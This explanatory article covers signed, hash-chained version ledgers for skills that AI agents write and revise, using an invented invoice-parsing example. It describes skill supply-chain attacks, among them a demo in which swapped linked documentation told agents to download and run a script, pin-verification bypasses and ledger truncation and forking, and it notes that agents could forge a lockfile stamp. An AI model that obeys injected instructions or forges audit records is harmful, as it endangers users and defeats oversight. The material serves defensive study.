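# Signed version ledgers for code written by AI agents, and how to revert to an earlier good version

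## Skills that agents write, and why their history is recorded

A version ledger for agent skills is an append-only record of the code and instructions that an AI agent keeps for reuse. Each time one of these packages changes, the ledger gains a signed entry that identifies the new version by a short digest of its exact bytes and names the version it came from. Programmers have kept histories of their code for decades, but a newer problem is that some agents rewrite their own stored procedures between tasks, often with nobody watching, and then act on the result.

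### What a skill is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, code or both that the agent loads to do a certain kind of task. The *Specification* for Agent Skills, an open format that began at the AI company Anthropic, defines a skill as a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The file has a short header, in which only a name and a description are required, followed by instructions in any form. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. To save space, the agent starts with only the names and descriptions of its skills. It reads a skill's full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens the other files as needed.

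The header's optional metadata can include a version number, but this is a label the author types, such as "1.0", and nothing ties it to the folder's contents. The format has no field for a digest, a reference to the previous version or a signature.

Some agents store plain functions instead. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and retrieved them by comparing their text descriptions with the new task (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*). Skills in the folder format usually contain no code. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found script files in only 14.6% of the 84,200 skills it collected from GitHub. Most of these skills are prose for a model to interpret, so a compiler can't catch errors in them.

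*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills from ordinary tools by who maintains them. The agent only decides when to call a tool, which comes from outside, but it proposes, checks and later revises the skills in a changing library. The same Python function can therefore be a tool in one system and a skill in another.

### How an agent rewrites its skills

A self-evolving agent writes, revises and stores its own skills from experience. The model's weights can stay fixed while the skill library changes. *Selm* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The agent retrieves a few skills relevant to its task, adds them to the model's context and attempts the task. It then records what it learned by adding, editing or deleting a skill in the library, or by voting one up or down to adjust the confidence placed in it. The next task starts from the updated library.

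Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, writes its own skills in everyday use. According to its documentation, *Skills 系统* ("Skills system"), the agent saves a new skill, for instance, after a complicated job that took five or more tool calls or after the user has corrected its method. It can also patch an existing skill by replacing one string of text with another, rewrite the whole SKILL.md, or delete the skill.

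Systems differ in how they check a rewritten skill before later tasks depend on it. According to Zhou and colleagues, Memento-Skills traces a failure to its cause, rewrites the skill, runs unit tests on the new version and can roll the change back. Li reports that Programmatic Skill Networks undoes a tentative restructuring if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. These checks catch faults that show up quickly and in the available tests. If a fault surfaces a month later, the older version must still exist, and somebody must know which one to restore. Late discoveries seem likely, because *Skill-V* (2026) reports that agents with existing self-evolving libraries usually respond to a failure by adding a new skill and rarely re-examine the ones they have already stored.

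### What overwriting destroys

Take an invented skill called parse-invoice, which reads suppliers' invoices for an accounts department. Its ledger has five entries.

| Entry | What the agent changed | How the version performs |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | First version, saved after a successful task | Reads one-page invoices |
| E2 | Adds invoices of several pages | Sometimes returns a page subtotal as the total |
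| E3 | Corrects the search for the grand total | Works well: all fifty of the department's test invoices come out right |
| E4 | Rewrites the reading of numbers after a German invoice | Faulty: misreads American totals |
| E5 | Adds sales tax, using the number reading from E4 | A useful addition that carries the same fault |

The fault in E4 is easy to make. The agent met a German total of 1.250,00, where the full stop groups the thousands and the comma marks the decimals. It changed the rule to "delete every full stop, then turn the comma into a decimal point", checked that this one invoice came out as 1250.00, and stored the change. The same rule turns an American total of 1,250.00 into 1,25000 and then 1.25000, so the department books a 1,250-dollar invoice at 1.25.

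If there were no ledger and the agent overwrote the folder each time, the folder would hold only the text of E5 when a bookkeeper noticed the tiny totals weeks later. The bookkeeper would have no earlier text to compare it with, so the changed rule would be hard to find, and there would be no sign of whether the agent, a colleague or an intruder wrote it. Restoring E3 would correct the totals the same afternoon, but E3 would no longer exist.

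Hermes works much like this. It changes existing skills wherever it finds them, even in a shared folder, if file permissions allow it. It also classes a skill as agent-created if the name is missing from its lists of shipped and installed skills. Nous Research warns that a skill the user wrote by hand therefore looks the same as one the agent saved.

Hermes does keep a digest of each skill that ships with it, and uses it to detect local edits. Updates skip any skill whose text no longer matches its digest. According to the documentation, a user who edits a shipped skill and then pastes back the current official text can still find the skill marked as modified. This happens when the official text has changed since the last successful update, because Hermes stores only the digest from that update. If Hermes stored a digest for every official version, it could recognise the pasted text.

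Keeping skills in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, solves much of the problem, since Git keeps the old versions and shows the differences between them. However, Li argues that ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but not which run, test or result in use justified accepting the change. The Git history of parse-invoice would show that E3 came before E4, but not that E3 had passed on fifty invoices while the evidence for E4 was one German invoice. The person or program making a change can also set the author's name in the Git record to anything.

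For any skill in use, a ledger should show which bytes the agent is running, what they came from, who approved them, and how to go back to a version that worked.

### How often skills change, and to what effect

Huang and colleagues searched GitHub for Git repositories (project folders stored with their history) that were active between September 2025 and April 2026. They collected 84,200 skills from 7,776 repositories, along with 750,898 related commits (saved sets of changes), or about nine per skill. They kept only skill files with more than three commits, which excludes skills that people wrote once and left alone, so these figures overstate how much a typical skill changes. Even in this group, 58.5% of the skills had fewer than five revisions after their creation, and only 4% had more than twenty. Revisions came in bursts, with 83.1% following the previous one within a week.

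The stated purpose of a revision is weak evidence of its effect. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 commits meant to improve security. The number of serious findings fell in 15.2% of cases with one scanner and 10.8% with the other, rose in 12.5% and 7.3%, and did not change in the rest. Scanners miss things, so some of the unchanged cases may be real improvements. Still, a reviewer who approves a change because of its description risks accepting one that doesn't improve security or makes it worse.

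Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, used a less strict inclusion rule. They took every skill file with at least two versions from a sample of 1,500 repositories, for a total of 3,159 skills in 856 repositories. That was 40% of the skill files in the sample, but the true share of revised files is probably higher, because they counted files as unrevised when they could not download the repository in time. The median time between versions was under three days.

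Of the revision commits, 37.6% carried an AI-agent or bot signature, against 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories. "Signature" in that study means a non-cryptographic attribution mark, which can be a line naming the agent as co-author, a footer that a coding tool appends, or the account name of a bot. Anyone can type such a line or delete one, so the share is a rough estimate of how much agents write, and the mark is weak evidence of who wrote any single commit.

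The study also measures how revising a skill changes the behavior of agents that read it. Wang and colleagues collected rules that maintainers had added to their skills, such as an instruction to run a particular checking command. For each rule, they wrote requests that required it without mentioning it, then tested the same models with the old and new versions of the skill. Across 16 open-weight models, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about a quarter with the old version to about two thirds with the new one, a gain of 41 percentage points. The study scored answers by matching text, so an answer that only repeated the name of the command could pass.

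In a harder test, four agents carried out 80 tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a project where they could run commands and write files. With the new version, they took the required action 23 points more often. Human judges, who did not know which version an agent had read, assessed the finished work of three of the agents and found it correct 10 points more often on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest initial scores, the gain was 6 points and could be due to chance. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, as they do in real products, about half of the gain in required actions remained. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points on the eight models tested.

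These effects hold for rules that a program can check and for requests that need the rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later commits in a rule's area need it, so the everyday effect of a revision is much smaller. They did not test harmful rules, but there is little reason to expect an agent to follow the correct new lines in a skill and ignore the mistaken ones. A bad revision therefore probably changes an agent's work about as readily as a good one.

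### Hash functions and digital signatures

A ledger rests on two tools from cryptography. A hash function H takes any string of bytes and returns a digest of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a one-line note or an archive of a large folder. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a digest that looks unrelated. Because there are more possible inputs than digests, some different inputs must share one. Security depends on nobody being able to find them, in two senses:

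- Second-preimage resistance: given an input x, it is infeasible to find a different input x′ with H(x′) = H(x).
- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different inputs x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′).

Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can choose both inputs. Finding a second preimage for an ideal n-bit hash by brute force takes about 2ⁿ attempts. Finding a collision takes only about 2ⁿᐟ², because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs tried. For SHA-256, that means about 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸ attempts, both far from feasible.

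The hash property that matters depends on who wrote the version. If E3's author is honest, an outsider who wants to swap its content without changing its digest needs a second preimage. An attacker who writes the version needs only a collision, which takes less computation to find. They can prepare a harmless text and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one approved, and swap them afterwards. Agents write skills partly from documents and web pages that strangers can tamper with, so a ledger has to assume that the author may be hostile and needs collision resistance as well as second-preimage resistance.

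specification.website's *Agent Skills Discovery* describes a draft convention for publishing skills on websites, in which each site lists the SHA-256 digest of every skill it offers. Anyone can check a downloaded skill against its digest, and if the list is genuine, this reveals whether the file was altered on its way to the user. But computing a digest requires no secret, so an intruder who controls the website can replace both the skill and its digest, and the check will still pass.

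A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the signing key secret and publishes the matching verification key. The signer uses the signing key to produce a signature s for a message m. Anyone can then use the verification key to check s against m, and the check returns either "valid" or "invalid". If even one byte of m has changed since it was signed, the check returns "invalid".

Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an attacker has no feasible way to produce a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. This must hold even if the attacker knows the public key and can have the owner sign any number of messages of the attacker's choosing. In practice, a signer often signs a digest of a whole folder, so the signature binds the folder only as firmly as the hash function resists collisions.

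Unforgeability guarantees only that whoever made a valid signature had the secret key and signed exactly these bytes. A reviewer who misses the comma rule can sign E4 in good faith, and that signature will verify just as the one on E3 does. Anything signed by a thief who has copied the key will also verify.

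## Content hashes: identifying a version by its bytes

A hash function takes a single string of bytes, but a skill is usually a folder of files. Before a ledger can record a content hash for parse-invoice, the ledger's designer has to choose how to encode the folder as one string. Programs that encode the folder differently will compute different digests for the same skill. A careless encoding also lets an attacker substitute a different folder with the same digest, without breaking the hash function.

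### From a folder to one digest

The usual method is to hash each file and then hash a list of the results:

1. List every file in the skill's folder, including hidden files. If the program skips a file, anyone can change that file without affecting the digest.
2. Write each path relative to the skill's folder, with forward slashes and in one Unicode form. The letter "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by an accent, and computers differ in which they store.
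3. Sort the paths by their bytes. Operating systems return files in no reliable order, and alphabetical order depends on the language settings.
4. Give text files uniform line endings. Windows programs often end a line with two bytes where Linux programs use one.
5. Record whether each file is executable, meaning that the system may run it as a program. Leave out owners, dates and other permissions, which vary from machine to machine.
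6. Apply a fixed rule to symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another path.
7. Hash the bytes of each file.
8. Write one line per file, with its mode, path and digest, and hash the whole list. The result is the tree hash, which serves as the skill's content hash.

The program should convert line endings once, when it first stores a version, and then hash and deliver exactly the stored bytes. If it converted them only while computing the hash, two folders that differ only in line endings would have the same content hash. That difference can matter because Linux may fail to run a script whose first line has a Windows line ending.

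For a symbolic link, Git hashes the path that the link points to and ignores the contents of the file at that path. If the file is outside the skill's folder, someone can rewrite it without changing the digest. A program could instead follow the link and hash the file itself, but then a skill could pull in private files from whatever machine it was on. The simplest rule is to refuse any link that leaves the folder.

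Version E3 of parse-invoice has two files, the instructions in SKILL.md and a script called scripts/parse.py. The script contains this line:

```
amount = float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

It deletes the commas that group thousands, so 1,250.00 becomes 1250.00. The list for E3 looks like this, with invented digests cut from 64 hexadecimal digits to six:

```
2 files
plain        8:SKILL.md           7c41e9
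executable  16:scripts/parse.py   b0592d
```

The number before each path is its length in bytes. Hashing the list gives the tree hash 91d6c8.

Suppose someone changes one character, replacing the comma between the first pair of quotation marks with a full stop. The script then deletes the decimal point, so a total of 1250.00 becomes 125000, a hundred times too large.

| What the program hashes | Digest in E3 | Digest after the change |
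|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 7c41e9 | 7c41e9 |
| scripts/parse.py | b0592d | 3ea7f4 |
| The list (tree hash) | 91d6c8 | e20b75 |

The script gets a new digest, while the instructions keep theirs. The new digest changes a line of the list, so the tree hash changes too. A reviewer who has both lists can see which file changed before opening either version. For large folders, Git computes a separate tree hash for each subfolder, so a program comparing two versions can skip every subfolder whose digest is the same.

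### Why the list contains lengths

Suppose a developer takes a shortcut and joins the path and contents of each file, with a line break after each part. Consider two folders. The first holds only SKILL.md, and the text of that file has three lines: "Read invoices.", "parse.py" and "print(1)". The second holds a SKILL.md with the single line "Read invoices." and a separate file, parse.py, that contains "print(1)". Both folders produce the same input to the hash:

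```
SKILL.md
Read invoices.
parse.py
print(1)
```

"print(1)" is a line in a document in the first folder, but in the second it is a program that the agent can run. An attacker could replace it with any code, get the first folder approved, and then deliver the second under the same digest. SHA-256 would have worked correctly, since it received identical bytes both times.

Writing the length of each part in front of it removes the ambiguity. With ⏎ standing for a line break, the two folders now give:

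```
8:SKILL.md32:Read invoices.⏎parse.py⏎print(1)
8:SKILL.md14:Read invoices.8:parse.py8:print(1)
```

A program can read either string from left to right by taking a number, then that many bytes, then the next number. Each string decodes to only one folder, so two different folders can never give the same string. An encoding is canonical if each folder also has only one permitted string.

Hashing each file first solves part of the problem because the digests all have the same length, so the contents of one file can't run into the path of the next. But paths still vary in length, and Linux allows line breaks in file names, so a carefully chosen name could look like an extra line of the list if the list didn't record the length of each path. A careful designer also puts different labels in front of a file's bytes and a list, as Git does with "blob" and "tree". Without these labels, a file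 containing only such a list would have the same digest as the folder the list describes.

### Storing, fetching and pinning

In content-addressed storage, a program stores each file under its digest. When a new version of parse-invoice changes only the script, the program finds SKILL.md already in the store and doesn't save it again. Two identical versions take up no more space than one, so bringing back E3 needs no second copy of its files. The store must keep the old files, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest.

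A user can fetch a version from any server, recompute the tree hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If the two match, it doesn't matter who runs the server or whether the connection was secure. The server can still refuse to deliver the files, and the check is only as trustworthy as the user's source for the expected hash.

Pinning a skill means recording the digest of one version and rejecting anything else. A lockfile records the pins for everything a project has installed. A Git branch name such as "main", by contrast, can refer to different files tomorrow. strickczq's *skm*, a small installer for agent skills, uses both kinds of reference. The user can name a branch as the source of a skill, and the installer fetches the files and writes the SHA-256 digest of the installed file tree into a lockfile. In "frozen" mode, it installs only what the lockfile specifies, so another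 machine gets the same bytes even if the branch has since changed. The update command looks up branches again but doesn't update skills that the user specified by a full commit digest.

Pins matter because attackers sometimes publish a harmless version first and change it later. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026), the security research group Zenity Labs found copies of popular skills on a public registry that were harmless at first. After the copies had gathered installations, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations, though that figure can count the same user several times. A user who had pinned an early copy would have kept the harmless text until choosing to update.

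A pin only works if the program that installs the skill checks what it receives. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but did not verify which commit they got. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the request lead to other code, for example by giving a branch a name in the form of a commit digest. An agent can prevent this by recomputing the digest from the files on disk and stopping if it doesn't match the pin. AIR is a security firm that sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such flaws.

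### The choice of hash function

A commit digest in most Git repositories has 40 hexadecimal digits, because Git's traditional hash function, SHA-1, produces 160-bit digests. Finding a collision in an ideal hash of that length would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Stevens and colleagues, in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017), exploited weaknesses in SHA-1 to find one in about 2⁶³. The computation, which Google spread over many machines, took the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card. It produced two PDF files that look different but have the same SHA-1 digest.

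Their files had the same beginning and the same ending, with a short stretch of differing bytes between them. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) removed part of this restriction. Its method takes any two texts the attacker chooses and computes bytes to append to each so that the digests match, at an estimated cost of about 45,000 dollars in rented computing. An attacker could use it to swap a harmless skill file for a harmful one after approval. Neither result provides a second preimage, so a file that the attacker had no part in writing is still safe.

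These results don't carry over directly to Git, which puts a short header in front of each file before hashing it. The two published PDF files therefore have different digests in Git, and an attacker would have to compute a new collision with the header included. In 2017, Git also adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects files with traces of known collision attacks and rejects them.

Git's move to SHA-256 has been slow. Git 2.29, released in October 2020, added support for SHA-256 repositories, and by August 2023 the project had stopped calling the feature experimental. SHA-1 was still the default in Git 2.51, released in August 2025, and the developers planned to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0. SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories could not yet exchange commits directly. Converting a SHA-1 repository gives every commit a new digest, so its users have to replace any pins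 to the old digests.

A new skill ledger has no such history to convert, so it can use SHA-256 from its first entry. It should record the name of the hash function and the version of the encoding next to each digest, so that old entries can still be checked if either one changes. If the skills are stored in an ordinary Git repository, the ledger can record its own SHA-256 tree hash alongside the commit digest, much as strickczq's lockfile does.

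### What the hash does not cover

A matching tree hash guarantees the bytes in the folder, while the agent's behavior also depends on things outside it.

Suppose parse.py uses a library to extract text from PDF files, and installs the latest release if the library is missing. The tree hash covers the line that requests the library, but the library's code can change with the next release. The author of the skill can fix this by adding a lockfile to the folder with the exact version and digest of each library. The tree hash then covers the lockfile and the digests in it. This helps only if the installer enforces the digests.

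*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) compares two lockfiles for agents. MCPShield records SHA-512 digests, which reveal changes to the configuration of the servers that provide an agent's tools, but it does not work out which dependencies those servers need. Bhardwaj's own SkillFortify searches for a set of versions that satisfies every skill's requirements and security limits, and records that set in its lockfile. In a test with 1,000 interdependent packages, the search took a median of 27 milliseconds, so speed is not a major obstacle to pinning every dependency.

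The model is harder to pin. A different model can follow the same instructions differently. If the accounts department switches models, the content hash of E3 stays the same, but the result on the fifty test invoices no longer shows how the skill will perform. A ledger can record which model was used in a test, but that record is incomplete if a company hosts the model and can update it under the same name.

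Text that the agent fetches from the web while it works is the easiest gap to exploit. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) dates the firm's report, *The Story of Skills* by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, to 22 June and examines the skill's files on GitHub. The instructions told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation online, treat it as the "ground truth", install the required software if it was missing, and handle the details without bothering the user. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file and points out that a careful author might write much the same instructions for any new software. But the links led to a domain that AIR owned, not to the Google site that hosts the real tool.

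At first, the linked page showed the genuine documentation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars on GitHub accepted the skill after a few days, and that every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram. Once people had installed it, the firm replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The skill's own files did not change, so their tree hash would have stayed the same, and pinning it would not have detected the swap.

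AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, and later wrote that it had seized control of them. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number, and the script only sent AIR the user's email address. The method is better supported, since other researchers have shown that scanners miss content behind a link, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that such content can change after a review. The only count of how common the weakness is comes from a press release by AIR (2026), which reports more than 17,800 public add-ons that depend on untrusted outside instructions.

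The author of a skill can copy the page into the skill's folder, where the tree hash covers it. The copy may go out of date, and each refresh is a new version that someone has to approve. Another option is to list the page's digest next to its address and have the program that fetches pages reject any other text. The model itself should not do this check, because it would have to read the page first, and a malicious instruction there could influence it. Neither method works for information that has to be current, such as exchange rates, so the user has to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

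### How far apart two versions are

The tree hashes 91d6c8 and e20b75 show that two versions of parse-invoice differ, but not by how much. The difference is a single character, yet a complete rewrite would have produced an equally unrelated hash. When the ledger holds both versions, a reviewer can compare the files line by line. But when a skill arrives from outside with no recorded history, its tree hash doesn't show whether it is a modified copy of one of the reviewer's thousands of approved skills.

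*Per-Component Skill Identity* (Liu, Wu and Li, 2026) proposes a second kind of digest for this purpose, a fingerprint that changes little when a skill changes little. The method divides a skill into up to three components: instructions, code and tool declarations. A language model called an encoder turns each component into a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The method then reduces each vector v to 320 bits. Each bit has its own fixed random direction r, and is 1 if the dot product v · r is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

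If the vectors of two components form an angle θ, a random direction gives them different bits with probability θ/π. Similar components therefore agree in most bits. The number of positions in which two bit strings differ is their Hamming distance, and Liu and colleagues define similarity as

similarity = 1 − (Hamming distance) / 320.

Each component takes 40 bytes, so a whole fingerprint takes at most 120 bytes, however large the skill. The fingerprint for parse-invoice would take 80 bytes, because the skill has instructions and a script but no tool declarations. Unrelated components score about 0.68 on average, well above the 0.5 that perpendicular vectors would score, because all skills share some vocabulary. The researchers treat two skills as near-copies if the weighted average of their component scores is at least 0.85. For a single component, that means at most 48 bits differ.

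They first tested the fingerprint on 100 skills in 20 groups of related versions. A randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 97.4% of the time, or 93.1% with the code preprocessing that is now the default. In a harder test, a language model rewrote five skills in ten ways, such as rephrasing the instructions or translating the code into another programming language. The fingerprint recognised 49 or 50 of the 50 results, depending on the run. A conventional comparison of character sequences, with a threshold chosen afterwards, recognised 45 and missed the five with both new instructions and new code. Nobody checked that the rewritten skills still worked. The fingerprint wrongly matched none of the ten unrelated pairs in this test, but with so few pairs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

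Two programs generated 360 malicious skills by tampering with harmless ones. The fingerprint matched 335 of the 360 to a harmless skill in the collection. It matched only three of the 44 malicious skills that attackers had really published, apparently because most of those were not copies of anything the researchers had on file.

Similarity is also a poor guide to safety. Liu and colleagues used the fingerprint to flag skills that resembled known malicious ones. Even at the threshold with the best overall score, this method wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless skills. Their own tool, which analyses what a skill does, wrongly flagged 7.2% and caught more of the malicious ones.

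A component still needs review even if its fingerprint has barely changed. Of the 262 tampered skills that the researchers could compare with their originals, 252 had edited instructions, and all 252 edited texts still scored above 0.85. The default preprocessing also strips comments from code, so an attacker can hide an instruction to the agent in a comment without changing the code's fingerprint. No one has yet tested the fingerprint against attackers who design their changes to evade it.

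Liu and colleagues therefore use the fingerprint to find the approved skill that a new skill resembles, and exact digests to decide which components to examine first. They have not measured how much work this saves. For parse-invoice, the fingerprints of E3 and E4 would probably be almost the same, since E4 changes only how the script reads numbers. The exact digests would still identify scripts/parse.py as the changed file, and a line-by-line comparison would show the new rule that deletes every full stop.

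## Parent links: recording what each version came from

The content hashes of E3 and E4 show only that the two versions differ, so the ledger uses a parent link to record that the agent made E4 from E3. The entry for E4 contains the entry hash of E3, which depends in turn on the entry hash of E2, and so on back to the first entry. Changing an old entry therefore changes the hash of every entry that descends from it.

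### The entry and its hash

A ledger entry has four parts:

- The content hash is the tree hash of the skill's folder.
- The parent links are the entry hashes of the versions that the agent started from. The first entry has none, most entries have one, and an entry that combines versions has several.
- The sequence number is the entry's position in the ledger, counting from 1.
- The metadata can include the date, the name of the agent, the task that prompted the change, test results, and the names of the hash function and the encoding.

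The entry hash is the digest of all four:

entry hash = H(content hash, parent entry hashes, sequence number, metadata)

The commas stand for the same kind of encoding used for folders, with a count added before the parent links. The curator signs the finished entry hash, and the ledger stores the signature next to the entry. Because the signature is not part of the hash input, a second person can sign the same entry without changing its hash.

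With invented digests, the ledger of parse-invoice looks like this:

| Entry | Number | Content hash | Parent link | Entry hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 5f20ab | none | a3e914 |
| E2 | 2 | 0c77d1 | a3e914 | 62b8f0 |
| E3 | 3 | 91d6c8 | 62b8f0 | d4071c |
| E4 | 4 | f83a56 | d4071c | 1be95d |
| E5 | 5 | 2d94e3 | 1be95d | 70ca46 |

If the department later restores E3, the new entry will have the same content hash, 91d6c8, but a different number and parent, and therefore a different entry hash. Parent links use entry hashes because a link to 91d6c8 would identify the files but not their history.

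### Changing an old entry

Suppose E2's metadata names a web page from which the agent copied its method for multi-page invoices. Someone with access to the ledger's storage deletes that reference to hide where the code came from. E2's files stay the same, but its entry hash changes from 62b8f0 to 9f3d28. E3 still has 62b8f0 as its parent link, so a program that checks the links finds no entry with that hash.

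The intruder can repair the link by writing 9f3d28 into E3. But this changes the entry hash of E3, so E4 needs a new link too, and then E5:

| Entry | Original entry hash | Entry hash after the change to E2 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | a3e914 | a3e914 |
| E2 | 62b8f0 | 9f3d28 |
| E3 | d4071c | 48e6b5 |
| E4 | 1be95d | b7209a |
| E5 | 70ca46 | c85b17 |

All the links in the repaired ledger match, but a bookkeeper who printed the old hash of E5 on last month's report can see that the ledger now ends in c85b17 instead of 70ca46.

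A cleverer choice of changes would not help the intruder. Suppose two different ledgers ended in the same full-length hash. If their last entries differed, they would form a SHA-256 collision, which nobody can feasibly find. So the last entries must be identical, including their parent links. The same argument applies to the parents, and so on back to E1. Someone who keeps a single 256-bit digest can therefore check a line of versions of any length.

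The check only shows that the history has not changed since somebody noted the hash. If the agent originally wrote a false remark into E2, the chain preserves it.

### Forks, merges and skills made from other skills

The versions of parse-invoice form a straight line, but they need not. Suppose a second agent, in the department's Zurich office, starts from E3 and adds Swiss totals, which separate the thousands with an apostrophe. Its entry, S, has number 6 and E3 as its parent. The history now forks at E3, since both E4 and S descend from it. If an agent later merges E5 and S, the new entry M has number 7 and two parent links:

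```
E1 ── E2 ── E3 ── E4 ── E5 ── M
            └─────── S ───────┘
```

Parents can also come from another skill's ledger. If an agent builds a skill called book-foreign-invoice from parse-invoice and a currency converter, the first entry in the new skill's ledger contains the entry hashes of the two versions it used.

With forks and merges, the chain becomes a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link points from a newer entry to an older one. "Acyclic" means that following the links never leads back to the starting point. A loop would need an entry whose hash depended on itself, and nobody can feasibly construct one.

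The graph helps a bookkeeper who has found the fault in E4. The lineage of M includes E4, so M may have the same fault. The lineage of S does not, so the Zurich version is probably safe. But "go back one version" is ambiguous at M, which has two parents, so the bookkeeper has to choose an entry by its hash.

Forks also weaken the protection the links give. Before the merge, no entry contains the hash of S, so an intruder could delete S without breaking a link. A gap between numbers 5 and 7 would reveal the deletion, but the intruder could fill it with a different entry 6. To prevent this, each entry's metadata can also include the hash of the previous entry in the ledger, whichever branch it is on. The hash of the latest entry then covers all the branches.

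The graph contains only the parents that somebody recorded, and people often copy configuration files without recording where they came from. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that 10.1% of the configuration files, which included automation scripts as well as instructions for agents, had exact copies in other, independent repositories. Of all the matching pairs, including near-copies, 75.5% were between different organisations. Content hashes reveal exact copies, but they can't show which file is the original because both have the same hash. A parent link shows which file was copied from the other, if whoever made the copy added one.

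### Why someone else must hold a recent head

Whoever controls the storage can change any entry and recompute every hash after it, which takes a computer less than a second for five entries. Signatures make this harder because the attacker would also have to sign the new entries. But two other attacks work even when every signature in the ledger is valid.

An intruder can remove the latest entries without breaking any parent links, because the links point backwards. Suppose the department corrects the comma fault in a sixth entry and an intruder deletes it. E1 to E5 still form a complete ledger with correct hashes, and any agent that reads it will go back to the faulty E5.

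The storage operator can also show different branches to different readers. The accounts department might receive one version of E5 and the auditors another, both with E4 as their parent. Every link would match in each group's own copy.

To detect either attack, someone outside the operator's control has to hold a recent head. Auditors who kept the hash of E5 will notice if anyone alters or removes any of E1 to E5, but not if someone removes a sixth entry that they never saw. Two readers can also compare their heads. If the hashes of their fifth entries differ, the operator has shown them different histories. If one reader has five entries and the other has eight, the second checks whether the first's head is among the eight. Witnesses, independent parties that check and countersign heads, can do this routinely.

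The operator also has to maintain the deception. *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, 2016) describes fork consistency, a property of some file systems. Once a server has shown two groups different histories, it must keep the groups apart permanently, because either group can detect the fork as soon as it sees an operation the other made after the split. In a skill ledger, an entry the auditors added to their branch would have a parent link that matches nothing in the department's copy.

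Torres-Arias and colleagues consider a permanent split easy to notice, because programmers also communicate through email and issue trackers and would soon ask why a fix was missing. Agents that update a shared skill library overnight may have no contact except through the library, so a split could be harder to notice, and someone has to set up the comparison of heads.

### A log without links

A log can contain a hash on every line and still give no protection against deletion. Compare two ways to compute the hash of line i:

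- Separate hashes: hᵢ = H(lineᵢ)
- Chained hashes: hᵢ = H(lineᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a log has one line for each of the five versions of parse-invoice, and someone deletes the line for E4. With separate hashes, the other four lines still match their digests, so the check finds nothing wrong. With chained hashes, the digest on the line for E5 depends on the deleted line, so the check fails. Separate hashes also don't reveal reordered or duplicated lines, and they let anyone change a line or invent a new one and compute a correct hash for it.

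Madatha describes a log of this kind in Rel(AI)Build, a program that manages the instructions and permissions of coding agents. Each command that changes something adds a line with the time, action, user, working directory and details, together with a SHA-256 hash "of its own content". The published checking procedure recomputes each line's hash and compares the first 16 hexadecimal digits. It never uses the hash of the previous line.

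Madatha's paper calls the log "hash-chained" and likens it to the method Haber and Stornetta published in 1991 for linking records by their hashes, but its pseudocode doesn't include the previous hash in each new one. The software itself may include this link. As described, the log detects accidental damage and careless edits, but anyone who can write to the file can remove a line unnoticed, so it can't guarantee the "complete and tamper-evident history" that Madatha claims. The paper's ten tampering tests changed the content of stored files, and the program caught all ten, but none of the tests described removed a line from the log. Adding the link would reveal removed lines, unless they were cut from the end of the log.

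Rel(AI)Build also stamps its lockfile with an HMAC, a digest computed from the text and a secret key. Madatha acknowledges that, by default, the program derives the key from the lockfile's location, so any other program running under the same user account can make a valid stamp. Agents often run under their user's account, so they could do this too. The paper suggests using an organisation's signing key instead, but Rel(AI)Build does not support one yet.

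### What else systems record

A parent link shows what a version came from, but not why the agent changed it or how well the old version worked. Several systems for evolving skills keep this information, mainly to help the agent make better changes.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Alibaba that improves a library of skills shared by many users. During the day, the system collects records of what the users' agents did. At night, an agent called the evolver reads them and edits the skills. The system then runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a language model compares the results. Users receive the new version only if it did better.

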